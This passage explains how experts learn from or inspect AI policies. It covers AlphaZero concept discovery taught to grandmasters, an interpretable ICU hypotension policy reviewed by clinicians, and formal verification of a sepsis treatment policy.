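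Chess players face the same dilemma, but they can test a strange move by working out what follows. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the representations inside its network. This may be one reason good players can often guess what its moves are for.

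Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people may not know. They represent each idea, or concept, as a vector, which is a list of numbers that picks out a pattern of activity in the network. To find one, they start from a position and compare the continuation that AlphaZero prefers with others that it explored and judged worse. They then solve

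minimise ‖v‖₁ so that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here v is the concept vector, z⁺ₜ is the network's activity after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is its activity after t moves of a worse one. The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. The concept should therefore be more strongly present throughout the preferred line. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed.

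The term ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the entries of v, ignoring minus signs. Keeping it small makes the vector sparse, so that most entries are zero and only the relevant activity remains. Suppose a network had only three internal numbers, which were 2, 5 and 1 in the preferred line and 2, 1 and 4 in the worse one. The vector (0, 1, 0) would give 5 for the first and 1 for the second, so it meets the condition with one non-zero entry. One of the AlphaZero layers that the researchers searched has 16,384 numbers. The formula as printed would also allow an all-zero vector, so the actual calculation presumably requires some minimum difference.

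This is a convex optimisation problem, which means that a computer can't get stuck on a solution that is only better than its neighbours. It produces many vectors, and some represent well-known ideas or apply to just one position. The researchers therefore filter them:

1. **Teachability.** They take an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chooses the finished version's move in positions that illustrate the concept. They train it on some of these positions and test it on others. It should learn more than it would from random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
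2. **Novelty.** They try to rebuild the vector from patterns of network activity in grandmasters' games, and then from patterns in AlphaZero's own games. They keep the concept only if AlphaZero's games always give the closer match. This removed another 27.1% of those that were left.

Fewer than 2% of concepts pass both steps. A concept counts as novel if it fits AlphaZero's games better than it fits the sampled human games, so a person may still have had the idea before.

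Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the concepts. Each first solved puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. Next, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
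|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. For eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is still more than twice that minimum, which is encouraging but much weaker evidence against luck than the reported error implies.

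There was also no control group, so the players may have learned only that these puzzles had surprising answers and looked harder for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but think that players at this level search for such moves anyway. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test. The researchers made a similar comparison for the computer student but not for the grandmasters.

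### What does this kind of teaching ask of a learner?

The grandmasters never received a name or description for any concept. They had to work out the rule from puzzles, as viewers of a policy summary do from clips. Learning from the puzzles requires following long lines of play, seeing why each alternative is worse, and noticing what several very different positions have in common. Few people could do this, and Schut and colleagues say that other learners may need different teaching.

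*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, includes more of the players' comments. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, let Black chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen, which seems to waste a move. AlphaZero's calculations contained only moves, but after studying them the grandmaster worked out the purpose and called the idea clever, because the advanced pawn gave White a target near Black's king.

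Expertise could also get in the way. One player found AlphaZero's move in a practice puzzle, but later rejected its move in a new puzzle for the same concept. The player worried that Black would try to keep a material advantage with a particular reply, but according to AlphaZero's analysis, Black's rook would be badly placed after that reply. In the final test, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. Schut and colleagues suspect that the grandmasters relied on strategies they knew better.

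This resembles the doctors' preference for guidelines, but the grandmasters could examine AlphaZero's reply to the moves they would have played. A doctor can't give a patient fluids, see what happens, then go back and try a vasopressor instead. Experts should therefore find it easier to learn from a policy in chess than in medicine, even if the policies are equally good.

### Letting clinicians inspect a policy

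Clinicians could also examine a policy before anyone uses it, when no patient is waiting. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) designed a policy for treating low blood pressure that could be reviewed this way in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*. Their method finds groups of similar patients who had received different treatments. The policy makes recommendations only for these groups and otherwise follows usual practice. This reduced 102,844 points in time to 19 groups, each with one of four recommendations: fluids, a vasopressor, both or neither.

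A clinician can read all 19 recommendations next to the average measurements of each group. Estimates from past records suggested that the policy would do better than current practice, but Zhang and colleagues warn that such estimates have major limitations and can't show that a treatment is safe. They trained three versions with different goals, and inspected the recommendations:

- In one group, blood pressure was only slightly low and most other measurements looked normal. Doctors tended to give a vasopressor, and so did the version trained to raise blood pressure. The two versions trained on survival recommended no treatment. This seemed reasonable, since doctors may have been reacting to a single number.
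- In the two groups with the lowest blood pressure, two versions recommended no treatment. The likely reason is that most of these patients died whatever doctors did, so the policy found little benefit in treating them.

A layperson who read the second recommendation might conclude that treatment harms the sickest patients. A clinician can see that the records may contain too few survivors to show a benefit. Feedback from clinicians also led the researchers to add more features and to limit the policy to patients whose blood pressure was clearly too low.

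It is less certain that clinicians reliably catch mistakes by inspection. An experienced clinician can think of a plausible reason for almost any treatment, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether clinicians notice bad recommendations. A study could test this by including a few bad recommendations among the 19.

Some faults also don't show in a policy's recommendations. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) examines a policy for a simplified model of sepsis with 716 patient states and 25 dose combinations. Model checking showed that the best possible policy would save 87.51% of the simulated patients and the worst 63.3%. The trained policy matched the best, so a test of its results would have found nothing wrong.

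Gross then removed the network's inputs one at a time and recalculated survival. The amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours mattered most. It was also the most important input in 93.4% of states in a second test, which shuffled each input's values between states. Gross suspects that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. A policy that does this could fail with patients unlike those in the model.

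The policy may rely on the previous dose for a more innocent reason. A network that has to handle only 716 states can do well by telling them apart, and the previous dose may happen to be a convenient way to do so. We can't tell whether this is the reason from a ranking of inputs, because it doesn't show how the policy uses them. Relying on earlier doses can also be reasonable. Doctors consider them too, for example when they hesitate to give more fluid to someone who has already had a lot.

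Gross disclaims medical expertise, and the model is a benchmark that nobody should use to guide treatment. A real review would need both medical and computer science knowledge. A doctor could not have discovered from the policy's recommendations that it depends on the previous dose, but judging when that dependence would endanger a patient takes medical knowledge that a computer scientist lacks.

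### Knowing the task and knowing AI

Knowledge of AI doesn't seem to replace knowledge of the task. About a fifth of the doctors in the simulated ward had experience of AI research, and Festor and colleagues found no effect of this experience on whether they stopped unsafe advice. In the Ms. Pacman study, people's backgrounds were only weakly related to how accurately they identified an agent's goal. Knowledge of AI is more useful for judging the explanation itself. Someone who knows how the AI Clinician's list of features was produced would not mistake it for the reason the system recommended a dose.

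If an expert has enough time, a supplier can reasonably ask them to connect a short list of inputs to an action, add facts the policy lacks, reject extreme errors and learn from worked examples. The doctors in the 86-person study spent over a minute on each case, and the grandmasters took much longer over their puzzles. A driver who has to take over from a self-driving car may have only seconds, so even a very experienced driver may need the explanation to state the conclusion directly.

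A lay user needs the missing steps written out in words and checked by someone else. If the robot's supplier states that a loaded robot has a 10% chance of falling on the stairs, a porter can judge whether that is realistic, while a visitor has to rely on whoever measured it. But neither can tell from knowing about stairs whether the robot's network takes that risk into account.
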